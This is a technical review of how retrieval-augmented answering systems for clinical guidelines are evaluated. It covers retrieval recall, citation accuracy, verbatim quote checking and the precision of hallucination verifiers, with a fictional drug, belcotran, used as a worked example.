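*CLADE* (2026) studies passages that narrow the answer without settling it, which Joren and colleagues class as insufficient. For example, "reduce the dose of belcotran if creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min" supports advice to lower the dose, but not a specific dose such as 50 mg. *CLADE* reports that the partial relevance of such passages is enough to stop models from declining to answer.

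*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests small models on a harder case, in which the researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. Instructions to decline to answer failed here, although according to *CLADE* they worked when the right passage was missing. A sufficiency rater would probably not help either, since the altered passage contains an answer. Only control over which documents enter the index can prevent this error.

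### What experts found in ordinary medical retrieval

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), a Yale-led study revised in December 2026, 18 medical experts checked each stage of a RAG system by hand, making 80,482 annotations. Half of the 200 queries were patients' questions and half were exam-style cases. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each query with and without retrieval, producing 800 responses.

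Each query had a list of must-have statements, the facts an adequate answer needs. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one of them, even partly. The search covered about 55 million articles and passages from PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks, guidelines and a clinical reference work, and returned 16 passages per query.

| | Patients' questions | Exam-style cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
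| Relevant passages among the top 16 | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Queries with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Must-have statements covered | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

The last row measures the same thing as context recall. Results were worse on every measure for exam-style cases. The researchers point out that the evidence an answer needs, such as the findings that separate two diagnoses, may not resemble the wording of the query. A similarity search can also match the wrong sense of a word. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

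Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall. GPT-4o's factuality, the share of its responses without a factual error, fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, a difference of 12 responses out of 200. Llama's completeness, the share of must-have statements that its responses covered, fell by 5.3 points. These were the largest drops. Llama's factuality fell by 1.0 point and GPT-4o's completeness by 0.3. Annotators agreed only moderately about factuality (0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so the small changes deserve little weight.

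The results for completeness are more informative when the must-have statements are grouped by what happened to their evidence:

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

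Both models covered more of the needed facts when they found and cited the evidence. When the search missed that evidence, they left out facts they had included when answering from memory, so a poor search can do more harm than no search.

Both answering models date from 2024, so the changes in factuality and completeness may not apply to current models. The models' age doesn't affect the retrieval figures, because the search used the query as written and no language model influenced it.

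### Repairing the search

Kim and colleagues then changed the system in two places:

1. The model first answers from memory, and this answer with its reasoning replaces the question as the search query.
2. A filter trained on the experts' relevance labels goes through the top 256 passages and removes those that it judges irrelevant.
3. The model answers the original question from what remains, up to 32 passages. If nothing remains, it answers without any.

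The first change lets the search use a diagnosis that the question never names, but a wrong first guess misdirects the search. In one child's case, the model's first guess was parvovirus, so the search found no evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis. The filter's F1 against the experts' labels was only 0.62, though GPT-4o without training scored lower, at 0.44.

The researchers tested nine models on 2,374 multiple-choice questions. Five of them show the pattern:

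| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Repaired retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

The repairs beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models, but the two strongest, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4, still did best with no retrieval. GPT-5.4 scored 1.0 point lower with the repairs than with no retrieval, which could be chance. With ordinary retrieval it scored 2.6 points lower, which is probably a real loss, and on published clinical cases that loss was 5.0 points.

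Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already know most of what common medical collections contain and public exams test, so retrieved passages add little, while irrelevant ones can still mislead. This is plausible, though the study did not test it directly. As the researchers note, it wouldn't apply to local hospital protocols, which no model has memorised, or to recently updated guidelines. Their test questions hardly covered either.

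### Why retrieval helped in guideline studies

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result with the German guideline on oral cancer. Five models answered 50 questions with and without the guideline. The search combined vectors with keywords, used a second model to re-rank the best 20 passages, and kept five. Recall was 92%, measured against the guideline sections the researchers had matched to each question.

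Claude Sonnet 5 compared the answers with reference answers and found hallucinated content in 42% of those written without retrieval and 4% of those written with it. Even for GPT-5, the rate fell from 28% to 4%. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Mistral Small, the weakest model, gained 0.94 points, while GPT-5's gain of 0.30 was not statistically significant.

The size of the fall in hallucination is less certain than its direction. In an earlier round, human reviewers flagged only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval, but the judge flagged 36%. When the experts scored answers again, their overall rate (16.5%) was close to the judge's (18.2%), so their standards had probably changed. They were also no longer blind, because they could tell 98.5% of the time whether a model had used the guideline.

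One likely cause of the contrast with the Yale-led study is the corpus. Vollmer and colleagues searched a single 156-page document, so almost every passage was at least about oral cancer. Lewis and colleagues also searched only guidelines in their NICE study, where retrieval raised faithfulness sharply. But a small corpus doesn't guarantee good retrieval. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) searched 11 US guidelines on preventive care, and its best system found the answer in its top three passages for only 57.6% of 59 questions. The study counted only passages that closely matched the wording or meaning of the reference answer, so it may have missed some good ones.

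The two studies also asked different kinds of questions. Vollmer and colleagues wrote their questions from the guideline, so it contained an answer to each one, often an exact recommendation grade that a model is unlikely to remember. The other study's questions came from patients and exam writers, who had no particular document in mind. Real clinical questions can be even vaguer. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) found that searches missed the right guideline when a patient's first symptoms did not yet point to one condition.

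The two studies largely agree that retrieval improves accuracy less when the model is already strong. Vollmer and colleagues nevertheless found that retrieval reduced hallucinations in every model, an effect that Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice tests could not measure. A hospital with a well-kept set of protocols is closer to the German study's setting, provided it tests questions as clinicians type them.

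### Supplying the whole guideline

A system can also skip the search and put the entire guideline in the prompt. *The Selection Bottleneck Versus Attention Diffusion*, a pilot study by Issaoui, Dawson and colleagues for a workshop at the AIME 2026 conference, compared the two approaches on a guideline for concussion in children. GPT-5.2 answered 52 questions and listed the recommendations it had used. Recall is the share of required recommendations it listed, and precision is the share of listed recommendations that were required.

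| Context | Recall | Precision | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole guideline | 1.000 | 1.000 | 45 seconds |
| Top 3 recommendations | 0.360 | 1.000 | 25 seconds |
| Top 5 recommendations | 0.473 | 0.789 | 25 seconds |

The perfect scores may overstate how well retrieval worked. The researchers built the lists of required recommendations from archived answers by an earlier version of their chatbot, corrected by one clinician per question. Any recommendation that both the chatbot and the clinician overlooked would be missing from the list.

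The low recall for retrieval also has a simple explanation, which is that too few passages were retrieved. If the model listed every recommendation it received, both retrieval rows imply about eight required recommendations per question (3/0.360 and 5 × 0.789/0.473 are both 8.3). Three passages could then have covered little more than a third of them, however good the search was. The pilot is mainly evidence against retrieving too few passages.

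Other results favour shorter contexts. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI* found that models followed condensed excerpts more closely than full guidelines, even when the full guideline was the right one. With ideal excerpts, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 96.2% adherence, and its remaining errors included following a striking symptom instead of a numeric cut-off. Sivakumar and colleagues found that all three small models they tested were more accurate with three retrieved passages than with whole documents. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 71% with the passages and 54% with whole documents.

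Giving the model a whole guideline is therefore reasonable if the model is strong, the document is short, and the clinician can wait. A large collection like NICE's still needs a search to choose the guideline. Most of any guideline is irrelevant to any one question, so auditors should expect context relevance to be close to zero under the 2023 formula and should not treat that low score as a fault in this design.

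### Locating the fault

For each question, Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether the search had found the answer and whether a judge rated the response as adhering to the passages. In their best system, 49.2% of responses passed both tests. In another 8.5%, the search had found the answer but the model did not use it. The largest group of failures, 33.9% of responses, adhered to passages that did not contain the answer.

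The paper calls this last group "lucky guesses", but the grouping isn't based on whether a response is correct. High-adherence responses made up 83.1% of the total, while only 71% of responses were correct, so at least 12% of all responses adhered to the passages and were wrong.

The same approach works with context recall and faithfulness. If there is no reference answer, a sufficiency rating can replace recall. Scores for individual questions are more useful here than averages, because an average can hide a few complete search failures among many successes.

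| Context recall | Faithfulness | Likely fault | Belcotran example | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | None that these scores detect | The passages and the answer both give 50 mg twice daily. | Omissions, and the version of the protocol |
| High | Low | Generation | The passages give a threshold of 30 mL/min, but the answer gives 25. | The verifier's verdict, then the prompt and the model |
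| Low | High | Retrieval | The search misses passage 2, and the answer gives only the full dose for a clearance of 30 mL/min or more. | The index, the query and the number of passages |
| Low | Low | Retrieval, then generation | The search misses passage 2, and the model supplies a dose from memory. | The search, then the instruction to decline when the passages lack the answer |

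## Checking citations and verbatim quotes

Context recall and faithfulness both treat the retrieved passages as one body of text. A clinician checking a claim will usually read only the passage cited for it. If the support is in a different passage, the claim still raises the faithfulness score, but the clinician can't confirm it without reading the other passages.

Mismatches arise because a model can combine several passages in one sentence without marking which part came from which. *Contradiction-Aware Grounded QA System for TREC 2025 BioGen* (Sahoo, Gagan N. and colleagues) treats grounding an answer in its context and attributing each statement to a source as separate requirements, and notes that ordinary RAG doesn't guarantee good attribution. Getting a model to add citations is much easier than getting it to attribute statements well. In the paper's tests, re-ranking the passages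 and putting one worked example in the prompt raised citation coverage from 50% to 100%.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures for answers with citations. **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their own citations, taken together, fully support. **Citation precision** is the share of citations that help to support their statement:

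citation precision = (F + P) / N,

where N is the number of citations, F is the number that fully support their statement, and P is the number of partly supporting citations that count. A partly supporting citation counts only if the statement's citations fully support it together and none of them does so alone. An answer needs both measures, because citing every page on the internet after each sentence would give high recall but very low precision.

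Suppose that the belcotran system answers from the five passages in the retrieval example and cites them by number:

| Claim | Passages cited | Do they fully support the claim together? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult with a creatinine clearance of 20 mL/min should take 50 mg twice daily. | 1 | No | 0 of 1 |
| The full dose is 100 mg twice daily and the half dose is 50 mg twice daily. | 1 and 2 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
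| Creatinine clearance should be measured before the first dose. | 4 and 5 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Adults with a clearance below 15 mL/min should not take belcotran. | 2 | Yes | 1 of 1 |

The retrieved context supports all four claims, so faithfulness is 1.0. Citation recall is 3/4 = 0.75 and citation precision is 4/6 = 0.67. The only claim its citation doesn't support is the dose the clinician asked about. Passage 1 gives the full dose for a clearance of 30 mL/min or more, so a clinician who follows the link will find 100 mg and may doubt a correct answer.

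Later studies changed the rules for precision. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) counts any citation that supports at least part of its statement. For example, a claim might say to measure clearance before the first dose and every 3 months, but cite only passage 4, which omits the repeat measurement. That citation counts toward precision under the *MedCite* rule but not under the original one.

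The benchmark in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) treats a citation as irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement just as well without it. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this rule can penalise two sources that contain the same information. If the claim about both doses also cited a leaflet that repeats passage 2, the benchmark would mark both the leaflet and passage 2 as irrelevant, although the claim needs one of them. Hospital documents often repeat each other, so the rule suits them poorly.

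### The Johns Hopkins study of verbatim quotes

Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested a stricter kind of citation, in which the answer quotes the guideline word for word next to each claim. If the quote is good enough, a clinician can check the claim without opening the guideline.

The sources were three American Heart Association (AHA) guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol and the prevention of cardiovascular disease, and the American Diabetes Association's (ADA) 2026 standards of care. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions about each of 74 subsections, 222 in all. In each set, one question asks for a fact, one describes a patient, and one asks how to discuss the subject with a patient.

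The researchers ran the search once and gave all fourteen models the same sections, so that differences in retrieval could not affect the comparison. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the sections using short summaries. In tests, it picked about four sections per question and included the question's source section 91.9% of the time, compared with 79.7% for the top five sections from a vector search and 72.5% for the top five from BM25.

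Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and attach a short verbatim quote to every clinical claim. The answers then went through four stages.

1. **Find the claims.** A program removes the citation markers and splits the answer into sentences. DeepSeek V4 Flash picks the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim. Each of these sentences is one claim, even if it makes several statements.
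2. **Look for a citation.** A citation covers the claim just before it. A program can apply this rule, but the choice of rule matters. GPT-4.1-mini tends to put all its citations at the end, so only 49.6% of its claims have one. If each citation could cover up to five claims, the figure would be 86.3%.
3. **Match the quote.** A program searches the cited section for the quoted words. It ignores differences in capitals, dashes and spacing, and allows an ellipsis if the pieces on either side appear in the right order.
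4. **Judge the support.** DeepSeek V4 Flash reads the question, the claim and the matching quotes, and decides whether the quotes support all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradict it.

A string match can therefore show whether the quoted words are in the guideline, but not whether they support the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds the question of whether the source is adequate for the user's situation. Neither the match nor the verifier checks this here, so a quote from a superseded guideline can pass all four stages.

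Allowing ellipses in quotes is risky with a dosing protocol. "Creatinine clearance of 30 mL/min or more: give … 50 mg twice daily" would pass the string match because both pieces appear in the belcotran protocol in that order, but the protocol gives 100 mg at that clearance. The verifier receives only the quote, so it would accept a claim with the wrong dose. Ellipses were rare in the study, and a hospital could ban them.

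The table follows seven of the models through the stages. Every figure is a percentage of all the model's claims.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quote | Quotes support at least part | Quotes support all | Supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
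| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

The lowest-ranked small models often misquote the guideline, so their citations fail before anyone has to judge whether the quote supports the claim. For example, only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes matched the guideline. All of Claude Opus 5's quotes matched, but most did not cover the whole claim.

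### Incomplete quotes and overstated claims

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, from 12 weeks' gestation, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy). The quote cited for this claim confirms the drug, dose and purpose, but not when to start. Zhang and colleagues call this an "unsupported addition", meaning that the claim includes a point that isn't in the quote.

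They define three other types of failure, all of which overstate the quote. Strength inflation turns "may be considered" into "should". Scope inflation extends advice for one group of patients to a wider group. A causal upgrade presents an association as causal.

To find out whether the additions were inventions, the researchers had DeepSeek V4 Flash search the sections that each model had already read. A program then confirmed that any text it returned was verbatim. The paper's counts for Claude Opus 5 give this breakdown of its 658 claims:

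| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes support the whole claim | 244 | 37.1% |
| Quotes support part, and the search found support for the addition | 316 | 48.0% |
| Quotes support part, and the search found no support for the addition | 29 | 4.4% |
| Claim overstates the quote | 54 | 8.2% |
| Quotes support none of the claim | 2 | 0.3% |
| No verbatim quote | 13 | 2.0% |

The first two rows add up to the 85.1% in the earlier table. Most of the failures were therefore incomplete quotes, and only a few claims may have been invented. The 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1%, though, because the researchers report no human check of whether the recovered text supports the claims.

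The 54 overstated claims are more worrying than the incomplete quotes. Of these, 40 strengthen a recommendation, 9 widen the group of patients and 5 turn an association into a cause. Longer quotes would not fix them, because the claims themselves are worded wrongly.

Quotes were incomplete partly because the researchers had asked for a short quote. When they instead asked for a quote that supports every point in the claim, the share of fully supported claims rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, and quotes became about 27% longer on average. The true gain for Claude Opus 5 is probably nearer 13 points than 17, because it scored 43.4% and 43.2% in two repeat runs with the original prompt.

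Claude Opus 5 also writes longer sentences, which contain more points to support. About half of its quoted claims have 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But if its quoted claims had the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4's, the share that are supported would rise only from 37.8% to about 45%, still far below GPT-5.4's 76.9%.

### How reliable the support verdicts are

Two annotators labelled 70 claim-quote pairs without seeing the verifier's verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.858 between the verifier and one annotator and 0.810 between the verifier and the other. It was 0.853 between the two annotators, so the verifier agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

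The disagreements suggest that the verifier was slightly too strict. Both annotators accepted all 30 claims it labeled fully supported. Of the 30 it labeled partly supported, one annotator rated 4 as fully supported and the other rated 5. If the same share of Claude Opus 5's partial verdicts were too strict, its result would be about 46% instead of 37.1%.

Both annotators co-wrote the paper, and 70 pairs is a small sample for fourteen models. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the sections, filtered the claims, judged them and searched for missing support, and it was also one of the models tested. Two other verifiers also rated GPT-5.4 far above Claude Opus 5. Among claims with a verbatim quote, GPT-5-mini judged 38.9% of Claude Opus 5's and 76.3% of GPT-5.4's fully supported, nearly the same as DeepSeek V4 Flash. Grok 4.3 was clearly stricter, at 29.6% and 64.1%.

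The questions are another limit. GPT-4o-mini wrote each one from a guideline subsection, so the guidelines answer them all. Two clinical professionals reviewed 135 questions from an earlier version. One approved all of them, and the other suggested rewording five. This shows that the questions are reasonable, but clinicians also ask questions that the guidelines don't answer, and Zhang and colleagues accept that models could do worse on those.

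### Citations to web pages and abstracts

Many systems link to a page or an article and leave the reader to find the relevant sentence. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a tool for auditing such citations. The tool compared 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 common medical questions.

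Between 50% and 90% of the responses lacked full support from their sources, which sometimes contradicted them. When GPT-4o, now an old model, used web search, about 30% of its statements were unsupported, all of them from about half of its responses. If all its responses were of similar length, roughly 60% of the statements in the affected responses were unsupported. Doctors' independent assessments agreed with the tool's results.

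Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026), in *VERICITE*, tested four models on 500 biomedical research questions from the BioASQ dataset. The models received three or five PubMed abstracts and wrote answers with citations. An NLI model then checked whether each cited abstract supported the sentence that cited it. It found support for only 27% to 41% of these sentence-abstract pairs, and for an even smaller share when the models received up to 15 abstracts.

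When the researchers supplied the abstracts that BioASQ's experts had chosen, the answers improved but the citations barely did, so poor retrieval can't explain most of the bad citations. The Johns Hopkins study also suggests this, because the text that its models' quotes left out was usually in the models' input.

One remedy is to search again after the model has written the answer. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of adding citations to answers to BioASQ's yes-or-no questions:

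| When the system adds citations | Llama-3-8B, recall / precision | GPT-4o, recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| While writing, from the retrieved documents | 35.4% / 38.7% | 53.9% / 57.3% |
| After writing, with a new search for each statement | 64.8% / 69.3% | 79.6% / 81.0% |
| Both (MedCite) | 74.9% / 69.5% | 84.9% / 83.9% |

Matching keywords worked better than comparing vectors for these later searches. In a separate test with Llama-3-8B, citation recall was 77.5% with BM25 and 65.9% with vectors. For a sentence about chlorotoxin, the vector search returned a document about calitoxin, a different toxin.

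Good citations do not guarantee a good answer. In another of the paper's experiments, giving Llama-3-8B retrieved documents raised its accuracy from 71.4% to 82.9% but lowered its citation recall from 59.1% to 49.0%. The researchers explain that a citation can support a statement that is irrelevant to the question. A citation can also fully support a claim about the wrong drug.

A citation added after the answer is written also doesn't show where the answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a document that supports a statement and one that the model relied on to write it. A clinician checking a dose needs only a document that supports it. But if a hospital changes the dose in its protocol, a model that generated the old dose from its training may keep giving it, and the next search may find an outdated leaflet to cite.

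### Why the support rates cannot be compared

A reader might conclude from these figures that GPT-4o with web search, at about 70% of statements, cites better than Claude Opus 5 at 37.1%. The studies measured different things:

| Study | What it counts | Text that must give the support | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claim sentences, including those without a quote | Short quotes | 13% to 78% |
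| Wu and colleagues | Statements, and whole responses | Cited web sources | About 70% of statements for GPT-4o with web search |
| Ma and colleagues | Pairs of one sentence and one citation | One PubMed abstract | 27% to 41% |
| Wang and colleagues | Statements for recall, citations for precision | All the cited documents together, for recall | 84.9% recall for GPT-4o with MedCite |

The amount of text that answers are checked against has the largest visible effect. Claude Opus 5's result rose from 37.1% to 85.1% when the researchers checked the same answers against whole sections instead of the model's own quotes. A web page contains even more text that could match a claim.

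The result also depends on whether we count claims or claim-passage pairs. In the belcotran table, passages 1 and 2 together fully support the claim about both doses, but neither fully supports it alone. Counting supported claims gives 1 out of 1, while counting fully supported pairs gives 0 out of 2.

The verifiers also differ in quality. Wang and colleagues compared automatic verifiers with doctors' judgements of whether citations fully supported a statement. Two small models trained for medical inference had kappas of only 0.26 and 0.18, GPT-4o had 0.41, and Mistral-7B had the highest, at 0.62. The kappa between doctors was 0.83. Ma and colleagues used a different NLI model, but verifier error may still explain part of the low support rate they found.

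### Showing only the guideline's words

A developer can avoid misquotation by having a program copy the text. For example, the model can give the numbers of the supporting sentences, and the program can then look them up. Zhang and colleagues mention LongCite, a set of models trained to cite sentences in this way.

Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, describe a system in which a language model or a trained classifier first picks out the relevant source sentences. A language model then drafts a template for the answer, and the system fills it with those sentences word for word. They built it for questions about patients' notes, but a hospital could apply the same design to its protocols.

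For a patient with a creatinine clearance of 20 mL/min, such a system would display line 3 of the belcotran protocol: "Creatinine clearance of 15 to 29 mL/min: give a half dose, 50 mg twice daily." The system doesn't paraphrase the line, so rewording can't change the threshold or strengthen the advice. The clinician has to match the patient to the range, which takes a few seconds and gives them a chance to notice an error.

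The system can still choose the wrong sentence. If the template begins "For this patient" and the program inserts line 2, the resulting claim is dangerous even though every word from the protocol is exact. A verifier should therefore check any words the template adds, and the program should copy each recommendation whole, with its heading and version.

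## How often the flagged claims are real errors

A verifier can flag supported claims and approve unsupported ones. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are real errors. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real errors that the verifier flags. Both can be much lower in a hospital than on a benchmark, partly because benchmarks contain many unsupported claims while a good clinical system produces few.

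### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a system writes 1,000 claims, 3% of which are unsupported. The verifier catches 80% of the unsupported claims and has a specificity of 95%, meaning it accepts 95% of the supported ones.

| | Unsupported claims | Supported claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 48.5 | 72.5 |
| Accepted | 6 | 921.5 | 927.5 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Only 24 of about 72 flags are real errors, so precision is 33%. In general,

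precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − s)),

where p is the share of claims that are unsupported, r is recall and s is specificity. If 20% of claims were unsupported, the same verifier would have a precision of 80%. At 1%, its precision would be 14%. A developer who improves the answering system therefore makes each flag less trustworthy, even though the verifier has not changed.

When errors are rare, precision depends more on specificity than on recall. Perfect recall would raise precision from 33% to only 38%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 50%. The general language model that Hobbs and Hinson tested wrongly rejected about a fifth of supported claims, so if 3% of claims were unsupported, only about one in nine of the claims it flagged would be real errors.

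False alarms also distort the faithfulness score. In the example, the verifier reports 7.25% of claims as unsupported when the true figure is 3%. An auditor who knows the recall and specificity can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − (1 − s)) / (r + s − 1) = (0.0725 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.03.

The correction is fragile, though. If the specificity were really 95% but the auditor believed it was 94%, the formula would give 1.7%.

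### The audit of four cardiology guidelines

Most evaluations of claim-by-claim checking assume the verifier's verdicts are correct. In November 2026, Masimov and colleagues published an audit that checked such verdicts by hand. In their system, GPT-4.1-mini checks answers that GPT-5.4 wrote from memory. It flags only claims it labels "refuted" and lets "unverifiable" ones through, so the audit mainly concerns contradictions.

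The 160 questions covered four ESC guidelines, and half concerned the newest, the 2025 guideline on valvular heart disease. One hundred were patient vignettes based on 89 real cases from published reports, and the other 60 were factual questions. Qwen3-Max, a model from a different company, drafted the questions to keep the GPT models' biases out of them. A practising internist corrected 40 of the questions and approved all 160.

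The researchers tested four retrieval set-ups three times each, giving 160 × 4 × 3 = 1,920 final answers. Within a run, all four set-ups checked the same first answer, so differences between their first verdicts come mainly from retrieval.

Before any correction, the verifier flagged 606 claims. Many were repeats of one claim across set-ups or runs, and the 606 flags came from 160 distinct claims (the match with the number of questions is a coincidence). The researchers sorted them into four classes:

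| Class | What the audit found | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | The claim contradicts the guideline. | 284 | 59 |
| Verifier error | The claim agrees with the guideline. | 235 | 75 |
| Cross-source deviation | Another source confirms the claim, and the guideline text does not directly contradict it. | 50 | 18 |
| Version mismatch | The claim follows a different version of the guideline. | 37 | 8 |

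When only true hallucinations count as real errors, the verifier's precision was 46.9% overall and 44.7% to 50.6% across the set-ups. Precision fell to 37% when each distinct claim was counted once, because the verifier tended to flag the same real error more times than the same false alarm.

A hospital might also count version mismatches as real errors, since advice from a superseded guideline is usually wrong in practice. That raises precision to 53%. A faithfulness audit would also count the cross-source claims, because the retrieved guideline text doesn't support them, raising precision to 61%. The other 39% of flags were false alarms under any of these definitions.

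The internist reviewed all 62 distinct claims that the first audit had marked as true hallucinations and reclassified three. The paper describes no similar review of the claims marked as verifier errors, so those labels are less certain, and the clinical check could lower the measured precision but not raise it.

### What the errors were

Of the 59 true hallucinations, 25 gave a wrong number, such as a cut-off or dose. Another 14 changed a recommendation's strength or direction, and 8 gave the wrong class or level of evidence. Six applied a correct statement to the wrong population, and the other six cited a part of the guideline that doesn't contain the claimed information.

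Most of these errors are close to the truth, which makes them harder to notice. Masimov and colleagues suggest that the model remembers a value from an older guideline, a neighbouring threshold or a related patient group. They propose a program that compares numbers and recommendation verbs. But Hobbs and Hinson tested a number-matching rule that rejected far more supported claims than unsupported ones.

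### Chunk size and filters

The first set-up kept each guideline table whole. The others split recommendation tables into one passage per recommendation, each with its class and level of evidence. Two of these also restricted the search, one to the guideline the question was based on and the other to the specific section of that guideline.

| Search | Passages in the index | Flags | Precision | True hallucinations found, of 59 |
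|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables | 525 | 141 | 44.7% | 42 |
| Split tables | 1,035 | 154 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Split tables, right guideline only | 1,035 | 157 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Split tables, right section only | 1,035 | 154 | 50.6% | 47 |

Splitting the tables raised the number of correct flags from 63 to 72, but added false alarms and found no more distinct errors. Restricting the search to the right guideline barely helped. Searching only the right section helped more, probably because a recommendation for another condition in the same guideline can look like a contradiction.

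The gain may not carry over to a live system. The researchers knew which section each question came from because they wrote the question from it. A hospital system would have to infer the section from the question, and a wrong guess would exclude the relevant passage. The six-point rise in precision could also be due to chance, given about 150 flags per set-up.

Of the 55 distinct claims that all four set-ups flagged, 56% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of the 50 that only one flagged. Requiring at least three set-ups to flag a claim would raise precision on distinct claims from 37% to 51%, but would miss 21 of the 59 known errors.

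### Why recall rose with three runs

A single run found only 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 true hallucinations, depending on the set-up, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. Of the errors a set-up caught, about 12% were caught in all three runs and more than half in just one. Masimov and colleagues attribute this variation to randomness in the models and recommend running the system three times where recall matters.

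As the paper describes the design, each run had its own first answer, so the figures don't show that checking one answer three times would find twice as many errors. If GPT-5.4 wrote a wrong threshold in the first run and the right one in the second, the second run had no error to catch, yet the calculation counts it as a miss. Part of the rise to 71–80% therefore comes from combining the errors of three different answers, only one of which a clinician would read. Testing the recommendation would require repeating the verification on the same answer.

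The recall figures also count only the 59 errors that at least one set-up flagged in some run, so the four set-ups together found all of them by definition. The audit did not cover questions without flags. Estimating how many errors went unflagged requires checking a sample of accepted claims.

### The second judge

Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the verifier, recheck the 606 flagged claims and 300 claims marked "supported", using the same prompt and passages.

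| Audit class | Flags | GPT-5.4 also refuted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | 284 | 234 | 82% |
| Verifier error | 235 | 113 | 48% |
| Cross-source deviation | 50 | 21 | 42% |
| Version mismatch | 37 | 15 | 41% |
| All | 606 | 383 | 63% |

If the system flagged a claim only when both models refuted it, precision would rise from 46.9% to 61.1% (234 of 383), but the system would lose 50 of the 284 correct flags. The improvement is modest because GPT-5.4 repeated nearly half of the verifier's errors. Both models come from OpenAI and were given the same passages, so a misleading passage could mislead both.

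The audit may have wrongly counted some of those 113 claims as errors, since two models refuted them and the paper reports no clinical check of that class. Even if all 113 were real errors, the original verifier's precision would be 65.5%, so at least a third of its flags would not be hallucinations.

The two models agreed on 74.2% of the 906 claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.505, which researchers usually call moderate. The verifier had flagged two-thirds of these claims, although flags were rare in the full set. Reweighting the sample to match the full set's proportions of flagged and accepted claims raises agreement to about 95% but leaves kappa at about 0.48. The higher agreement mostly reflects the many claims that both models accept.

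*PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, also requires two judges to agree before it counts a claim as wrong. Its judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from different companies and can search the web, so they are less likely to have the same weaknesses or rely on the same bad passage. The rule still favours precision over recall, because an error goes uncounted if either judge misses it.

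### The blind review of accepted claims

To estimate what the verifier had missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict. Of the 300 claims that GPT-5.4 had re-judged, the internist reviewed all 11 that GPT-5.4 had refuted and a random 89 of the other 289.

The internist found five errors. Two answers gave the same wrong threshold for atrial high-rate episodes, 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The other three errors were excluding 130 mmHg from a blood pressure target that includes it, raising a class IIa recommendation to class I, and making too many patients eligible for exercise.

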